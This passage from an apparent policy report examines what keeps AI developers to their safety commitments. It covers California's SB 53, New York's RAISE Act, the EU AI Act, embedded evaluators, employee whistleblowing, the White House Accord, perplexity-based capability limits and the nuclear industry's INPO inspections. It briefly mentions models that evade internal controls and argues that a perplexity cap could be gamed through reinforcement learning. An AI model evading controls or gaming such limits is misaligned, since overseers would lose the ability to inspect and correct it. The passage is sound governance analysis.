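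The OpenAI Foundation is nearest to a real test. Since October 2025, OpenAI has briefly lost first place on capability, fallen behind on revenue and struggled to raise money, but the foundation has kept control so far. OpenAI also tightened its safety rules, though more likely because of its security failures in 2026 than because of its ownership. If new investors make more power a condition of investing, OpenAI will have to tell the attorneys general before making any significant change to its governance.

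## What outside a company keeps a commitment in force?

The commitments OpenAI made to two attorneys general bind only that company. Laws, outside evaluators, employees and agreements between rivals can put pressure on several companies at once. Whether they help a company keep its commitments after it loses its lead depends on who enforces them, what consequences a breach brings, and whether the pressure fades once the company is behind.

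### Laws on safety frameworks

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), such a company must publish a safety framework and comply with it. If the company breaks its own framework, only the state's attorney general can seek a penalty, of up to $1 million per violation.

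The company still chooses what to promise. In its analysis for legislators, *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that the bill set no particular standards. Legislators had removed independent audits that would have started in 2030 and lowered the maximum penalty, which had been $10 million, to meet opponents' objections. Anthropic supported the bill.

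SB 53 also lets a company lower its own standard, as long as it publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days. In February 2026, the law therefore did not stop Anthropic from dropping its promise to pause. It also seems to let a company loosen its framework, release a model under the looser rules and explain the change up to a month later. A month is a long time when a capability lead rarely lasts more than about three.

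Weakening a promise without notice is now riskier. When Meta deleted two words from its framework in March 2025 and kept the same version number, it did not have to explain the change. Today it would probably have to publish an explanation. xAI's removal of its honesty limit in June 2026 looks like an obvious case for the attorney general to examine, if Zhu is right that the company published no explanation and if the change counts as "material".

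The fine is tiny for a leading developer. Anthropic took in $1 million in revenue about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. In the extended Armstrong model, a penalty can substitute for a lead only if it is large compared with the prize. A lawsuit might do more damage than the fine by alarming customers.

SB 53 partly blocks the argument from marginal risk. It excludes dangers from information already public, but only if people can get that information from a source other than a general-purpose AI model. So a company can't disregard a danger because a rival's chatbot provides the same instructions. But a company can write a competitor clause into its framework, and using that clause properly would count as complying.

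OpenAI has designated its *Frontier Governance Framework* under California's SB 53, but its competitor clause is in a separate document, the Preparedness Framework. The *Frontier Governance Framework* bars the company from releasing a model whose remaining risk is above an acceptable level. The Preparedness Framework goes further, requiring safeguards during development for models with Critical capability. OpenAI might be able to break its promise on development safeguards without breaking the framework that California enforces. It still could not legally mislead the public about doing so, because SB 53 also bans materially false statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk.

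New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar. Legislators passed a tougher version, but the state softened it after pressure from the technology industry, according to Andrews in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. The maximum penalties fell by 90% (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*). But the act also lets a new state office write rules, so New York may be able to tighten some details without passing another law (Pozza, Scott and White (2026), *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*).

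| Law | Who enforces it | Maximum fine | May a company lower its own standard? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | State attorney general | $1 million per violation | Yes, if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | State attorney general | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Yes, on similar terms |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | Yes, but it must still reduce serious risks |

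Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, an idea that California had dropped. An auditor can establish whether a company followed its framework, but this provides limited assurance if the company has just rewritten the framework.

The EU's rules are the strictest of these. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, whatever they have committed to in their own frameworks. Companies that sign the accompanying code of practice also agree to go ahead with a model only if they judge the remaining risk acceptable. They set the criteria for that judgement, but the Commission can challenge it. Since August 2026, the Commission has also been able to impose fines of up to 3 percent of annual revenue, which is $1.5 billion for a company with revenue of $50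 billion.

None of these laws has an exception for a company that a rival has overtaken. But a company that fell very far behind might eventually escape SB 53. California's Department of Technology must advise each year on whether the law's definitions still pick out developers "at the frontier", and legislators said they wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier.

Congress could also override the state laws. Amodei wants any federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed, and he doesn't want compliance to protect companies from ordinary lawsuits over harm they cause. Mowshowitz agrees, and adds that such lawsuits can't ensure safety by themselves.

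### OpenAI asks for a stricter law

In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, an AI law the company had once opposed. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, reports that no major AI developer had asked for changes to the law before. OpenAI wanted the law to cover models still in training or testing, to make developers monitor those models for serious incidents, and to strengthen security throughout development.

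The request followed the break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI had disclosed although SB 53 did not require it to. The law requires a developer to report a loss of control over a model only if it causes death or injury. Legislators had narrowed several categories of incident in this way to satisfy the bill's opponents. In November, California sued OpenAI over the break-in anyway, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made it foreseeable, according to the Los Angeles Times.

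OpenAI had both safety and commercial reasons to want the change. It was already paying for extensive monitoring, so a legal duty would add little to its own costs and could add a lot to its rivals'. A company under competitive pressure may therefore come to favour regulation. But OpenAI's narrow definition of a serious incident covered conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose that organisation's confidential information, so a model that evaded controls only inside OpenAI might not count.

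### Evaluators with an employee's access

Tests of released models reveal little about how a company behaves internally. In September 2026 Amodei proposed that AI companies accept embedded evaluators, outsiders with roughly the same access as an employee. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its rivals, and Amodei says the company has since begun working with such evaluators. He also wants legislation to require them.

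Embedded evaluators have no authority over a company, so their influence comes from what they publish, as when METR disclosed that Anthropic's August risk report understated its acceleration. But Anthropic decided how much of METR's later evidence to redact, and a company that admits evaluators voluntarily can also ask them to leave. A company that had fallen behind and was cutting corners would be most tempted to do so, since an honest report would then be most embarrassing. Evaluators who expect this may soften their criticism to keep their access. A legal right of entry and funding from outside the company would each help with both problems.

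### Staff who leave, object or publish

Employees already have the access that evaluators want, and they have sometimes pressured their company successfully. In May 2024 reporters revealed that, under OpenAI's exit agreements, departing employees could lose shares they had already earned if they criticised the company. OpenAI dropped the terms within days. The next month, current and former employees of OpenAI and other developers published an open letter asking for a right to warn the public. *SB 1047*, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of an earlier bill, quotes their doubt that special corporate structures would be enough.

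SB 53 protects some of these employees, namely those who work on the risk of serious incidents. A company may not punish them for reporting a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or a breach of the law. If an employee shows that the report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

But the protection covers only reports to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company. It doesn't cover telling a journalist or an outside evaluator such as METR. One of OpenAI's dismissed researchers said he lost his job over how he communicated with METR. The protection also doesn't cover an employee who objects to a weaker framework that the company adopted legally.

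Google's record on military work suggests that staff pressure can fade. In 2018, when Google led in AI research, about 4,000 employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google let the contract lapse and published principles that ruled out weapons work. In May 2024, when Google was trying to catch up with OpenAI, nearly 200 Google DeepMind employees signed a letter asking the company to end its military contracts. Google removed the weapons ban from its principles in February 2025.

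Google's position is only one possible reason for the difference. Far fewer people signed the second letter, and mass layoffs in the technology industry had made protest riskier. Employees who own shares in a company that is behind may also want it to catch up, and could oppose a costly safety measure with the power that OpenAI's staff showed in 2023.

### The White House Accord

Rivals can also make promises to each other. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of oversight. Each company should monitor its models for dangerous abilities and misbehaviour, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent auditor, and have a committee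 of independent directors oversee the results. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards.

The accord creates no legal duties or penalties. Trump called it "morally binding", while Amodei told reporters it was only "a start" (Basu 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Companies don't have to publish their audit results, so a breach might not embarrass them publicly.

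Gan applied his racing model to the accord and concluded that it would not slow the race, because it lets each company choose its own speed. Better audits could still reduce risk by making companies do more safety work. But in the model, if all three companies raise the share of computing power they use for safety from 5 to 25 percent, they also raise the share they use to make AI more capable, from 50 to 75 percent. The risk of catastrophe falls from 75 to about 54 percent, whereas it would fall to about 4 percent if the companies also followed a common rule on speed.

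### Agreements that nobody can check

An agreement can let a company slow down without losing ground, because its rivals slow down too. Investors did not punish Anthropic for its November delay, but customers can still leave for a faster rival. The agreement helps only if each company can check whether the others are complying. In Gan's model, a company that secretly gains six months on two equal rivals raises its chance of winning the market from 33 to about 44 percent. A company that expects its rivals to cheat has less reason to comply, as in Fudenberg and Koh's models.

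The chance of getting caught matters as much as the punishment. Suppose cheating would earn Alder, the invented company from earlier sections, $10 billion, and discovery would cost it $25 billion in lost contracts and legal penalties. Alder gains by cheating unless the chance of discovery is at least 40 percent. If discovery cost only $12 billion, the chance would have to be at least 83 percent. Embedded evaluators could therefore make an agreement between rivals much stronger, provided they could report a breach to the other companies.

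Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a more ambitious agreement on 30 November 2026. AI companies would set limits on how far their models may exceed human ability and move past each limit only after showing that their safeguards were adequate. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested measuring ability by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. A model that gives the correct next word a probability of 1 in 10 every time has a perplexity of 10, and lower perplexity means better prediction.

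Jared Kaplan of Anthropic responded on 4 December by publishing his company's perplexity figures and offering to collaborate. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also expected that limiting it would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success at tasks. A company could use this method to make a model much better at hacking, for example, without making it better at predicting text, which is what perplexity measures. Inspectors would then find that every company was obeying the limit, even though the danger it was meant to contain was still growing.

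OpenAI made its proposal when Anthropic was ahead on revenue and on the Artificial Analysis index. Limits like these tend to help whoever is behind, because the leader reaches each one first and has to stop until it can justify continuing. Kaplan's objections likewise serve the interests of a company that is ahead. But they are good objections, and Anthropic had just delayed its own training, so it was not simply defending its speed.

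Antitrust law is another obstacle. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok. According to the Associated Press, they claim that the companies' leaders formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. Public statements are weak evidence of an agreement, since each leader could have reached the same view independently, but a written pact on speed would be much stronger evidence.

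When competitors agree to restrict output, US courts usually condemn the agreement without considering its benefits. They are more lenient towards joint safety standards, weighing the benefits against any harm to competition. Companies therefore take less legal risk by agreeing on how to test models than by agreeing to build them more slowly. In Gan's model, however, a rule on speed reduces the danger far more. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman thought safety work didn't need to wait for one. When the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts in November, most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

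### How nuclear operators inspected each other

US nuclear power companies built a system of mutual inspection that has lasted more than four decades. In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission blamed poor training and management as well as equipment, and told the industry to set and police its own standards. That December, the companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every company that ran a nuclear plant joined.

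The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) sends a team, including staff from other companies' plants, to each plant roughly every two years. The team spends about two weeks watching operators work and comparing what it sees with INPO's standards. INPO then discusses the problems with the plant's managers and gives the plant a grade from 1 (best) to 5. *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), by the political scientist Joseph Rees, describes the consequences of a bad grade. INPO revealed the grades at a private meeting of the industry's chief executives, so a negligent executive had to face all the others. The industry's mutual insurer also took the grades into account when setting premiums.

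INPO's pressure sometimes failed until the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, intervened. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but its owner, Philadelphia Electric, had not fixed the problems. In March 1987 the NRC shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then told the company that its management was unlikely to fix the plant's problems, and its two most senior executives soon left.

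US reactors became much more reliable after 1979. In 1980 a typical reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year, and by the late 1990s it had fewer than one. Over roughly the same period, the industry's output rose from under 60 percent of its maximum to nearly 90 percent. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but the NRC also tightened its rules after the accident, and there is no group of plants outside INPO for comparison. Inspectors also missed serious problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found damage that neither INPO nor the NRC had noticed: acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin lining to hold in the pressure.

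The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations relied on conditions that AI companies mostly lack. One was shared liability. Since 1975, all US reactor owners have been required to contribute if an accident at any reactor costs more than its owner's insurance covers. The maximum contribution was $5 million per reactor at the time of Three Mile Island and is now more than $150 million. Operators also feared that another accident anywhere would turn the public against all of them. AI companies share some of this reputational risk, and Anthropic and Meta have disclosed incidents similar to OpenAI's. But they don't pay for each other's accidents, and they could gain customers when a rival's reputation suffers.

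Nuclear operators also had little reason to hide things from each other. Most were local monopolies in the 1980s, so a company could let another operator's engineer study its control room without risking sales. Reactors that later moved into competitive markets did not become clearly less safe, so monopoly may not have been essential. Still, operators don't win customers with secret designs, whereas a Google engineer inspecting Anthropic could learn research methods worth billions of dollars. Independent evaluators avoid part of this problem, though they lack the authority of a fellow chief executive.

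AI companies also have no close equivalent of the NRC. The European Commission can order a model off the EU market, but no US agency has a standing power to license frontier models or shut down their training. The federal government can improvise. In June 2026, according to Fortune (2026), it used export controls to take Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off the market until the company had strengthened their security. Other developers can't easily predict when the government would do that again or how to avoid it.
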